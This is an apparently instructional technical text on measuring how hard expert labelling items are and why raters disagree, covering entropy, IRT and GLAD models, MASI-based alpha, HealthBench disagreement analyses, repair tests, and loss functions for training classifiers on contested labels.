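Final votes can be misleading about how hard it was to agree. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), AI judges gave a verdict on each of several candidate answers, then debated. Among the 298 candidates that the researchers followed throughout, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 55.4% to 95.3% after one round of debate and 99.3% after three. A developer who looked only at the final votes would conclude that agreement had been easy on almost every candidate. Clinicians may well hold out longer than AI judges, as the sleep technologists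 did in the structured adjudication described earlier.

The same paper found that harder items were more likely to drop out. In one run, 277 of 600 candidates were lost by the first debate round because software could not read at least one judge's reply. The judges' first verdicts had been right for only 70.8% of these, against 92.0% of those that remained. Clinicians' hardest items could be lost in a similar way if a project deadline passes before they finish them.

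Averaging can also hide disagreement in a final score. For *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed severity ratings that were more than one point apart. They settled most of them, and the researchers averaged the rest. A 2 and a 4 become a 3, which looks the same as two clinicians agreeing on 3. The researchers kept both ratings, so the disagreement can still be recovered.

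### Raters' own sense of difficulty

How hard people find a task can differ from how long it takes them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two education experts answered questions about labelling rules in one task, and labelled examples and explained their choices in another. The tasks took about the same time, 179 and 169 minutes per expert, but the experts rated the mental effort at 7 out of 7 for answering questions and 3.5 for labelling. Only two people gave ratings, and they rated whole tasks rather than single items, but the gap is large.

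Annotators who misread the material often find the choice easy. In the completed record for the antidepressant pair, P4 missed the word "suddenly" and rated the difficulty of the choice 2 out of 5. Low difficulty ratings on a split vote may therefore be a useful sign of error, although two clinicians with opposite convictions can also both find a choice easy.

### Two items with the same vote

Suppose the five clinicians judge both the misreading version and the values version of the antidepressant pair, and split 3 to 2 each time. When they review the first, someone points out the word "suddenly" and the two dissenters change their votes within a minute. When they review the second, they go through three four-minute rounds and nobody changes their vote.

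| | Misreading | Values |
|---|---|---|
| First votes | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| Entropy of first votes | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rounds | 1 | 3, unresolved |
| Clinician-minutes of review | 5 | 60 |
| Changed votes | 2 | 0 |
| Final votes | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 |
| Entropy of final votes | 0 | 0.97 |
| Mean difficulty rating | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The first votes don't distinguish these items. The number of changed votes does, but a developer who takes more changes to mean more difficulty would rank the items in the wrong order. Annotators may change their votes because an item was easy once someone noticed the error.

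A score of "3, unresolved" is also different from "3", because the panel still had not agreed after three rounds. Agreement would have taken at least four rounds, if it was possible at all, so averaging the score as a 3 would understate the effort that the hardest items need.

### Estimating difficulty and skill together

A 3 to 2 vote among novices may mean less than the same vote among specialists. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, accounts for this by estimating the difficulty of questions along with the ability of the people who answer them. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

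P(correct) = logistic(θ − b)

where θ is the person's ability and b the item's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* also describes two extensions. One multiplies θ − b by a discrimination value, which is high when an item separates strong from weak raters sharply. The other adds a minimum chance of success from guessing.

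An exam has an answer key, but a set of contested labels usually doesn't. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, a model that estimates the correct labels at the same time as skill and difficulty. For a question with two answers,

P(correct) = logistic(αβ)

where α is the rater's skill and 1/β the item's difficulty. With a skill of 2, a rater is right 98% of the time when β is 2 and 73% of the time when β is 0.5. As difficulty grows, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. In the Rasch model, by contrast, a hard item can push a weak rater's accuracy far below 50%.

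The fitting procedure resembles the one for Dawid-Skene, but estimates annotators' skills and items' difficulties instead of error profiles. Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which online workers had labelled as showing enjoyment or only politeness. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of photographs, while majority vote matched them on 72%.

In a simulation with 50 raters, where half the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4%, and majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but a majority of such a panel would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was presumably the reverse. These tests check the inferred labels, not whether the difficulty estimates are accurate for any particular item.

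### Why five raters are too few

A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose five clinicians all have a skill of 1, and A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand. Let p be each clinician's chance of being right about this item, and q = 1 − p. If the vote is 3 to 2, either the three are right or the two are, so the likelihood is proportional to

p³q² + p²q³ = p²q²

When p is one half, β is zero and the difficulty is infinite. A 4 to 1 vote has a difficulty of about 0.8, and a unanimous vote has a difficulty of zero. One clinician's mistake can therefore raise an item's difficulty from about 0.8 to infinity.

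Whitehill and colleagues avoid such extremes with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the votes. With their prior for β, the three difficulties become about 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, which are more sensible but depend heavily on that assumption. When the raters are equally skilled, the vote tally alone determines the estimate, so GLAD ranks the items in the same order as entropy. GLAD can add information beyond entropy only when the raters differ in skill and the developer has enough votes to estimate those differences.

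*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* finds this imbalance between annotators and items in real data. The researchers fitted models to six datasets without the correct labels, then compared the estimates with those from models that had the correct labels. The estimates of annotators' ability matched well on five datasets, but the estimates of items' difficulty matched less closely and less consistently. In one dataset of animal photographs, the models had far more evidence about each annotator than about each image, because each annotator had labelled about 2,600 images but each image had only about five labels.

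Adding raters doesn't always make difficulty easier to recover. It was especially hard to recover with the two extended models on a dataset with about 51 labels per image. Annotators were right about 95% of the time on average, so perhaps most images were too easy for differences in difficulty to show. Small panels are still a serious limitation. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) notes that estimating all the parameters together typically takes many raters per question, when its own setting had at most three. A large total number of votes doesn't guarantee enough from each rater either. *CleanPatrick* (2025) applied GLAD to 496,377 votes from 933 medical crowd workers, some of whom had cast more than 15,000 votes and others only one.

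Like Dawid-Skene, these models assume each question has a correct answer, so they can rate a question as hard even when all five clinicians understood it perfectly and disagreed because their values differ.

### Difficult for people or difficult for models

To avoid paying for large panels, a developer might instead measure how hard an item is for a machine learning model. Mickus and colleagues tested whether this works with 29 models, 24 of them small and five with around a billion parameters. The task in two of their three datasets is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in the third it is to judge the sentiment of a text.

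One study compared human dissensus and entropy with nine kinds of model-based measure. Some reflect a model's confidence, such as how widely it spreads probability over the possible answers. Others reflect training dynamics, such as how early in training a model settles on the label most people chose.

The model-based measures correlated only weakly with human disagreement. The highest correlations were 0.44 on the first dataset, 0.25 on the second and 0.23 on the third, and some were close to zero. In linear regressions, human disagreement always explained less than 20% of the variation in a model-based measure.

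The model-based measures were also inconsistent with one another. Measures of uncertainty were low on items that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong, and highest in between. For the small models on the first dataset, disagreement between models correlated with their failure rate at 0.95 on items that most of them got right and at −0.85 on items that most got wrong. This is partly arithmetic, because models that all give the same wrong answer don't disagree. But it means that when a model is confident about an item, the item may be easy for it or the model may have completely misinterpreted it.

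The researchers concede that more accurate models might track human disagreement better, and today's models are much stronger than the ones they used. Noise in the human votes also lowers the correlations, particularly on the sentiment dataset, which had five votes per item. Training on soft labels helped some measures but didn't close the gap. The study didn't include people's own reports of difficulty, which the researchers suggest could give different results. For now, a developer who wants to weight training examples by difficulty should say whose difficulty the weights represent.

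### When emergency physicians disagree

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement among experts on a question with ordered answers. Twenty emergency physicians read descriptions of medical problems, and five of them rated each case. They chose how urgently the person needed care: monitoring at home, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department now. They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible.

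The researchers scored each pair of votes by the square of the number of levels between them, then averaged over all pairs. A case counted as ambiguous if the average exceeded 0.75. If three physicians choose 24 to 48 hours and two choose the emergency department, six of the ten pairs differ by one level, so the score is 0.6 and the case is not ambiguous. If four choose 24 to 48 hours and one chooses home, four pairs differ by two levels, so the score is 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6. The first case has the higher entropy, at 0.97 compared with 0.72. Distance is more useful for urgency because whether someone stays at home matters more than whether they see a doctor today or tomorrow.

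Of the 667 cases that physicians rated, 217 were ambiguous. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.041 for these and 0.863 for the rest, but the gap is largely a result of sorting the cases by disagreement. The researchers attribute the splits to clinical uncertainty. They may often be right, but the physicians rated each case only once, so some of the splits probably come from misreadings.

Letting physicians choose two levels partly separates doubt from disagreement. If all five choose both "24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department", the distance between their labels is zero, even though they all found the case borderline. Of the benchmark's 697 consensus cases, some of which have labels from earlier datasets, 170 have a label that spans two levels. A developer who measured only the distance between labels would class these 170 as easy.

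Linzmayer and colleagues then had one emergency physician from outside the panel review 20 of the most divided cases, in which the votes ranged from home to the emergency department. The reviewer saw the panel's votes, chose a level and described where the uncertainty lay. The reviewer's choice matched the panel's middle vote in only 6 of the 20 cases, and it matched the choice of GPT-5.4, an AI model that had also seen the votes, in 10.

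The reviewer also read GPT-5.4's description of the uncertainty, without knowing its source, and rated it at least 4 out of 5 in every case, including the 10 in which the two had chosen different levels. In one of those, a person had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. Both identified whether the difference was new as the crucial question, but the reviewer chose the emergency department and GPT-5.4 chose home.

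The researchers interpret this as a difference in where each sets the threshold. However, the person or a relative might know whether the pupils had always differed, so the case may be underspecified, and asking that one question could make one of the hardest cases in the benchmark easy. The review also relied on one reviewer and included no deliberately poor descriptions for comparison, so the high ratings may partly reflect generosity. The 20 cases are unrepresentative even of highly divided cases, because the researchers picked ones in which GPT-5.4 changed its answer after seeing the votes.

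### Using disagreement between models to direct experts

Even an imperfect measure of difficulty could help a developer decide where to spend expert time. He and colleagues tried this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring, using 29 labels for what a tutor was doing, plus "none". Six language models from different companies applied an early version of the labelling rules to 6,595 utterances. The researchers then calculated

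normalised entropy = entropy / log₂ n

where n is the number of models. The score is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if all differ. An even split between two labels scores only 0.39 with six models, so scores from panels of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

In the most successful version, two experts each labelled 60 utterances on which the models had disagreed, and explained their choices. They didn't see the models' answers. Another language model used these explanations to rewrite the rules. The six models then applied the new rules to 4,032 other utterances. Their combined answers matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 53.4% with the early rules and 57.8% with a version that the experts had revised over six months. Labelling and explaining took each expert less than three hours.

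Those hours built on six months of practice, during which the experts had also labelled the test utterances. The study covered one project and had no group in which experts explained randomly chosen utterances. It therefore supports asking experts for reasons, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing utterances by model disagreement.

He and colleagues also found that the models' majority answer was less accurate when the models disagreed more. Some decline is inevitable, because if three models give three different answers, at least two are wrong. The finding doesn't show that experts found the same utterances difficult. In the urgency benchmark, more than half of the pooled answers from three leading models fell on a single level in 91% of the ambiguous cases, and the models' answers were much more concentrated than the physicians' votes. A developer who looks only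 where models disagree would probably miss some cases that divide experts. It would be sensible to choose most items for review by model disagreement and add a random sample of items on which the models agree.

### Reporting difficulty

The developer should store the four components separately, along with the number of raters, the formula and the rule for ending discussion. The first votes and final votes matter most, because anyone can recalculate spread from them later. Nobody can recover clinicians' ratings and times that weren't recorded.

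Combining the components into one score loses information, even when the formula looks reasonable. Suppose a developer averages the entropy of the first and final votes. The misreading item scores (0.97 + 0) / 2 = 0.49. Another item might start at 5 to 0 and end at 3 to 2 because one clinician noticed a danger during a routine check and persuaded a colleague. It would also score 0.49, even though the panel has resolved the first item and has only just found the problem with the second. Phan's proposed format, which has one difficulty score between 0 and 1, would lose the same information unless it also kept the components.

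A single number can be worthwhile when it serves a particular decision, and the decision then determines which component to use:

| Decision | Most useful component |
|---|---|
| Which items to review again | Spread of the first votes |
| How much expert time to budget | Clinician-minutes, with unresolved items marked |
| Whether one label can represent the panel | Dissent left afterwards |
| Which prompts to check for missing information | Clinicians' own ratings, read alongside their reasons |

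None of these numbers is a cause of disagreement, so "difficult" shouldn't be in the list of categories, where clinicians could choose it instead of looking for the reason. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates the source of a group's uncertainty from its amount. It treats ambiguity and disagreement as different sources, and sends an item for group discussion only when disagreement is the main one. The group then writes a guideline for similar cases. A developer who ranked items only by total uncertainty would also send the group ambiguous items, including some it couldn't usefully debate until someone supplied a missing fact.

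## Checking that the categories mean something

Clinicians could write "value disagreement" beside every split vote, and the record would look complete. Before paying for thousands of these labels, a developer can test the categories on a smaller batch with four checks:

1. Do people working independently assign the same categories?
2. Do the categories predict where new raters will disagree?
3. Does the matching repair work? Adding missing context should shrink disputes over underspecification but not disputes over values.
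4. Do raters stand by the answers that nobody marked as errors?

Coders may apply a category consistently even if it doesn't explain why annotators disagree. For example, two coders could agree perfectly on which prompts contain a question mark, but that wouldn't explain why clinicians disagreed about the replies.

### Do independent people choose the same categories?

For this check, two or more coders read the item, the votes and the reasons, then choose categories without seeing one another's choices. The ToxiREX annotators settled their categories partly by discussion, so they would have had to choose them again separately.

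For disputes with several causes, the usual measure is again MASI, which Passonneau (2006) introduced in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) gives the formula:

MASI similarity = overlap × factor

The overlap is the number of categories that both coders chose, divided by the number that either chose. The factor is 1 if the two sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a category the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance is 1 minus the similarity.

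| Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Overlap | Factor | Similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {verbosity, format} | {verbosity, format} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {verbosity, format} | {verbosity} | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {verbosity, format} | {verbosity, taste} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 8/9 |
| {verbosity, format} | {taste} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

MASI doesn't correct for chance, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*, so researchers often use its distances in Krippendorff's alpha:

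alpha = 1 − observed distance / expected distance

Suppose two coders label four disputes. They both choose value disagreement for the first and underspecification for the second. On the third, one chooses value disagreement and guideline ambiguity, while the other chooses only value disagreement. On the fourth, one chooses annotation error and the other chooses value disagreement. The distances between their answers are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1, with a mean of 0.417. To find the expected distance, the developer pools the eight answers and averages the distance over all 28 pairs, which gives 0.702. Alpha is then 1 − 0.417/0.702 = 0.41, which is lower than the alpha Zhang and colleagues reached with their ten causes.

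Hamming agreement, an alternative to MASI, treats every category as a separate yes-or-no question, so two coders count as agreeing on every category that neither chose. With the seven options in the clinicians' set, someone who chooses only annotation error and someone who chooses only value disagreement agree on five out of seven, or 71%. With the 31 categories in Menzner and Leidner's own media-bias example, two such coders would agree on 94%. The usual chance correction removes this inflation because it gives no weight to categories that nobody uses, but Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative, gives those categories the most weight.

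Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the formula before seeing the results and checking agreement on each category separately. Separate figures matter here because coders might agree well about verbosity but hardly at all about whether a dispute concerns values or a gap in the rules.

Language models could assign the categories cheaply, but agreement between models is a poor substitute for agreement between people. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) needed labels for whether later research had answered a scientific question, partly addressed it, posed it again without resolving it, or ignored it. Assigning these labels calls for a similar kind of judgment to categorizing disagreements. A non-expert, a professional annotation team and five language models each labelled the same 90 items.

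| Pair of raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The non-expert and the professional team | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each of the five models | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The guidelines already had ordered decision steps and worked examples. Mao concludes that the taxonomy itself was underdetermined, meaning that careful readers could apply its definitions and reach different labels. The non-expert was also the first author of one of the systems under test, and a difference in expertise may explain some of the low human agreement. But the professional team agreed little better with any model. With 90 items, each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, too small to explain the gap between 0.17 and 0.60. A developer who compared only the two newest models would have thought the labels fairly reliable.

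Category names can affect the labels too. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, the main model's agreement with its own earlier labels was 0.57, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 when it repeated the task unchanged. The model also never used one of the four codes. Coders might respond to the connotations of "value disagreement" as well as its definition, so a developer shouldn't rename categories midway through a project.

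### Do the categories predict new disagreements?

Coders who know that a vote was split can find a reason for it even if that reason didn't cause the split. For a fair test, they should assign categories before a new group of raters votes, or at least without seeing that group's votes. For example, the coders would label some items as lacking information, and the developer would check whether the new raters disagree more about those items than about the others.

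Borgohain and Mariathas ran the largest test of this kind, using HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI. In HealthBench, physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply meets a criterion, such as asking for information it needs. The data contain 60,896 grades from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a combination of prompt, reply and criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The researchers first divided up the variance in the grades:

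| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Left over at case level | 81.8% |

The 81.8% remainder combines disagreement between physicians with differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognised, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. About 94% of cases had exactly two graders. If two graders differ 22.5% of the time, the variance within a case is about half that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, and about 23 of the 81.8 percentage points come from differences between replies that both physicians recognised.

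Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases would be contested. For some predictors they report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen contested case scores higher than a randomly chosen uncontested one (guessing gives 0.5).

| Possible predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| The criterion | Explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement |
| Medical specialty | None of 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons |
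| Seven outlying physicians | Removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points |
| Value-laden wording in the criterion, plus text lengths | Explained 1.2% |
| The dataset's own labels for theme and type of criterion | Reduced the leftover variance by 0.12%, which was not significant |
| Simple features, such as word counts and number of graders | AUC of 0.58 |
| Embeddings of the prompt, reply and criterion | AUC of 0.485 |

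Reply quality predicted disagreement better, with an AUC of 0.689. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good replies and split over borderline ones. However, the researchers measured quality by the share of physicians who passed a reply, using the same grades that defined disagreement. When they left out each case's own grades, quality explained only 3.0%.

They had more success with categories of uncertainty. In a separate process, physicians had tagged some prompts as having reducible uncertainty (missing context or ambiguous phrasing), only irreducible uncertainty (genuine medical ambiguity), or neither. The tags covered 8,526 cases:

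| Category | Cases | Contested | Odds ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | Reference |
| Only irreducible uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement, which are the contested share divided by the uncontested share, are 0.280/0.720 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 with none, a ratio of about two and a half. A separate set of tags shows that physicians also disagreed more often when prompts lacked context. They disagreed on 35.3% of those cases and 25.8% of cases with enough context, an odds ratio of 1.56.

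But the three categories explained only 3.4% of the disagreement. A developer who flagged every case with reducible uncertainty would catch about 59% of the contested cases, but 72% of the flagged cases would be uncontested. So the categories describe a real tendency but are poor at identifying which cases will be contested.

The figure might be so low for several reasons. If physicians were evenly divided over a case, two of them would still agree half the time, so even perfect categories could not predict every split. The tags also describe prompts, not individual cases. Each tagged prompt has about 12 cases, and physicians can disagree about their replies and criteria for different reasons. Some disagreement may also be random. No physician graded the same case twice, so this can't be measured directly, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline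 breast biopsies repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Medical ambiguity had no effect, which is more surprising. Physicians may agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good reply should admit it. HealthBench asked them whether a reply met a criterion. Ambiguity might matter more if they were asked which treatment they would choose. The reported comparison doesn't adjust for the criterion. If prompts with missing context tended to have criteria that were more contested, that could explain part of the odds ratio of 2.55.

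Categories can also be reliable without being predictive. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) tested whether words such as "not", "most" and "only" make people disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. When Choi classified 60 sentences again after at least three days, the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.93. But these features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement across 3,113 items. Each item had labels from 100 people, so small panels can't account for the weak relationship.

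### Does the matching repair work?

A category can predict disagreement without identifying its cause. For instance, prompts that lack context might also describe more unusual medical problems, which clinicians might disagree about even with all the facts. A repair test is stronger evidence because it changes only the suspected cause.

A developer could take disputes that coders attributed to underspecification and disputes that they attributed to values. A random half of each group gets a relevant fact, such as the dose. The other half gets a fact of similar length that shouldn't matter, such as the user's home town. New clinicians then vote on all the items. If the categories are right, the results might look like this:

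| Category | Contested with an irrelevant fact | Contested with a relevant fact | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Value disagreement | 40% | 38% | −2 points |

Disagreement can drop by chance when people vote again on disputed items, and the irrelevant fact controls for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point drop, the developer needs about 80 disputed items in each half. Showing that the two categories respond differently takes about 210 in each half of each category, or 840 in total.

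The closest published test is *Judgment Sieve*, in which people rated the similarity of words and the toxicity of online comments. Adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of items, those individual raters were least sure about, reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines written after group discussion reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. Part of each reduction may be the same kind of chance drop.

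Adding context to every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.06% and 3.54%. People who know more about an item can be surer of their answers and still disagree. In a simulation, matching the repair to each item's problem reduced both ambiguity and disagreement among the most uncertain items, while giving every item the same repair reduced one and increased the other. But the benefit of matching was not statistically significant once the researchers included items that received no repair. The raters were crowdworkers, so this evidence is only suggestive about experts.

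*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) tested a similar repair on chatbot replies to underspecified requests, adding context as follow-up questions and answers, for example about the user's level of knowledge. The context often increased agreement between AI judges but only sometimes between people. People agreed much more when one reply satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. This makes sense, because context can't settle a choice between two replies that suit it equally well. If a repair fails, then, the category may be wrong or the added fact may not distinguish the replies.

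When a guideline is ambiguous, the repair is instead to rewrite the rule. A rewrite can hide a difference in values, as the rule about caution could. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found another problem when they tried to repair rubrics without human labels. They divided rubrics for three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and identified the ones on which five AI judges disagreed most. They then had another model rewrite those criteria and, as a control, an equal number chosen at random from the rest.

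On a dataset of news summaries, alpha between the AI judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The increase was 0.074 larger than in the control, so choosing the contested criteria mattered. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the difference in Kendall's tau was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Neither kind of agreement improved by the researchers' standards on the other two datasets. One of these was HealthBench, where the edits affected only 15% of the items, which would have made any benefit hard to see.

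Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model picked a clear interpretation of each criterion, but not necessarily the one the experts had in mind. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. For the clinicians' panel, a rise in agreement after a rewrite would show that the wording affected the votes. The developer would still have to check that the new votes reflect the intended rule, because all five clinicians could now agree on a reading of "more helpful" that leaves out safety when it was supposed to include it.

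### Do raters stand by their answers?

The natural way to check for annotation errors is to have annotators review their own answers. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each one they chose, for a total of 1,933 explanations.

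At least a month later, the same four people saw every label and explanation, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints at perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second put it at as much as $5. One annotator had written that the second sentence followed from the first, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation. Another had labelled the pair a contradiction because the text mentioned cents and not dollars. That annotator later rejected this explanation too, although two of the other three accepted it. Both labels were errors by the researchers' definition, but the contradiction label would have counted as legitimate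 if the annotator's colleagues had decided by majority.

| | Explanations kept | Different labels per item | Alpha with MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their authors | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most colleagues | 1,601 (82.8%) | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 different labels given to the items, 129 (about 15%) were errors by the standards of the annotators who gave them. Many items still had more than one label that an annotator stood by, which is good evidence that the disagreement wasn't all due to carelessness. The rise in alpha is less informative, particularly when colleagues decide which labels are errors, because people tend to reject labels they would not have chosen themselves. Of the 153 rejected explanations for "neither", 92 were rejected by colleagues but still accepted by the annotator who wrote them.

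Outsiders would have struggled to find the errors. The researchers ranked the labels in several ways, from most to least likely to be wrong, and counted how many of the top 100 were errors by the authors' standards. Random order would give about 15. Ranking by colleagues' judgments gave 47, by GPT-4's judgments 46, and by the votes of 100 crowdworkers 35, so even in the best ranking, more than half of the top 100 were not errors. Newer models may do better, and *EVADE* (2025) explores using them to write the explanations as well as check them.

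The clinicians' panel could follow the same procedure. A month after voting, each clinician would see a sample of old votes and reasons without names. If they withdrew 3% of the votes in the value disagreement category, the category would be mostly free of errors, while 30% would mean the original review had missed many mistakes. As in that review, they should say whether they are correcting a slip or have changed their minds. *VariErr* did not separate the two, although its annotators read their colleagues' explanations alongside their own.

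People also differ in how readily they admit errors. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and found that an annotator one standard deviation above average in the tendency to reject their own explanations had about 3.3 times the average odds of doing so. This estimate is rough because there were only four annotators, but it suggests that "annotation error" partly measures how willing annotators are to back down.

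Chew and colleagues also found that labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, though this figure is inflated because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. Yet annotators were *less* likely to withdraw their own answers on those items (odds ratio 0.68). The researchers interpret this as a sign that annotators found their own readings coherent, even when others disagreed. But almost any answer to an ambiguous question may be easy to defend, so although standing by an answer shows that it wasn't a slip, it doesn't show that it was a considered judgment.

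### When people disagree about why they disagree

Chew and colleagues found that annotators differed almost as much in how strictly they judged one another's explanations. Developers want categories because raters disagree about the answers, but this finding suggests that coders may disagree about the categories too. A second set of categories could explain the coders' disagreement, but people could disagree about those as well, and so on.

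One solution is to ask annotators questions they can answer without a theory of disagreement. A clinician may not know whether a dispute is about values, but can say whether a high dose would change their vote, or whether they had noticed the word "suddenly". Mao similarly recommends using fewer labels and conditions that people can check, and testing human agreement on the labels before relying on them.

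Another reply is that a noisy category can still be useful if the developer knows its error rate. Suppose coders correctly flag 80% of underspecified disputes, but also flag 20% of the others. If they flag 38% of all disputes, the developer can estimate the true share:

(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30

About 63% of the flagged disputes would then really be underspecified, compared with 10% of the unflagged ones. If adding the missing fact cuts disagreement by 20 points in underspecified disputes and has no effect elsewhere, disagreement would fall by about 13 points among flagged disputes and 2 points among unflagged ones. The noise would shrink the difference from 20 points to about 11, which would still be visible.

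A category that is right 63% of the time may be good enough for a developer deciding when to ask about the dose, since an unnecessary question does little harm. It wouldn't be good enough for deleting minority votes as errors. Labels for rarer causes would be less reliable. If only 5% of disputes were underspecified, the same coders would be wrong about five out of every six they flagged.

Measuring the error rate runs into the same regress, because someone has to know the true category. Sometimes the developer can build an item so that its category is known. For example, deleting the dose from a complete prompt makes the prompt underspecified, and if clinicians then disagree about it, coders should flag it as underspecified. A dispute about values is harder to create, although the Annotator Policy Models study did something similar by giving AI raters different instructions about weapons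 and drugs.

Mao measured a model's false-positive rate by giving it mismatched papers. The model had originally judged that later papers engaged with 74% of the 90 scientific questions. When Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question, the model still reported engagement for 20%. Mao therefore treats 20% as the baseline for every engagement rate in the study, and argues that comparisons between systems are safer than absolute rates. To check this, Mao had three AI judges test four comparisons. None of the 12 results reversed the original order, although three were ties.

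By the same logic, a developer might trust the finding that value disagreement is twice as common in one dataset as in another, but not that it causes exactly 38% of disputes. Even the comparison is reliable only if coders make mistakes at similar rates in both. In Mao's test, the false-positive rate was 1 in 16 for one system's highly specific questions and 5 in 16 for another's generic ones. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but coders may well apply more false labels to vague items. The developer should therefore measure the error rate separately in each dataset.

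## Training classifiers on contested labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each item one of a fixed set of answers. Suppose the developer wants a classifier that checks whether a chatbot's reply is safe to send, and asks the five clinicians about reply B on its own. Three say it is unsafe and two say safe. The classifier gives each answer a probability, and training lowers a loss, which measures how far those probabilities are from a target. To use the votes or the recorded causes of their disagreement, the developer has to build them into the target or the loss.

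### Five ways to write the loss

Let q be the probability that the model gives an answer and p the share of clinicians who chose it.

| Option | Loss for one item |
|---|---|
| Majority label | −ln q(majority answer) |
| Every vote as its own example | −Σ ln q(vote), added over the votes |
| Soft label | −Σ p ln q, added over the possible answers |
| One output per rater or group | −Σ ln q_r(vote), where q_r is the output for the rater or group that cast the vote |
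| Extra output for the disagreement category | Soft-label loss + λ × category loss |

Xu and Jurgens describe models with one output per rater, in which a shared network reads the text and a small separate layer produces each rater's output. The trained classifier predicts how each clinician would vote on a new reply, and the developer can average the predictions or keep them separate. When thousands of raters have labelled only a few items each, there is too little data to train the separate layers. Other models instead represent each rater as a short list of numbers, which a shared layer combines with the text.

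The last option adds a yes-or-no prediction for each disagreement category. If r is the predicted probability of a category, its loss is −ln r when the clinicians recorded it and −ln(1 − r) when they didn't. The setting λ controls the weight of these losses. Training the shared network to recognise a missing dose might also improve its safety predictions. Xu and Jurgens describe a similar design by Fornaciari and colleagues, in which the extra output predicts the vote shares. Predicting the category itself appears to be untested. Since uncertainty categories explained so little of the disagreement in HealthBench, any gain in accuracy would probably be small. The output could still be useful for telling a user what information is missing.

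### Why separate votes and soft labels are nearly the same

Suppose the classifier gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9. As with preference pairs, the gradient for the "unsafe" score is the predicted probability minus the target, and training moves the score in the direction opposite to the gradient.

| Target | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.9 − 1 | −0.1 |
| Five separate votes, averaged | (3 × (0.9 − 1) + 2 × (0.9 − 0)) / 5 | 0.3 |
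| Soft label | 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.3 |

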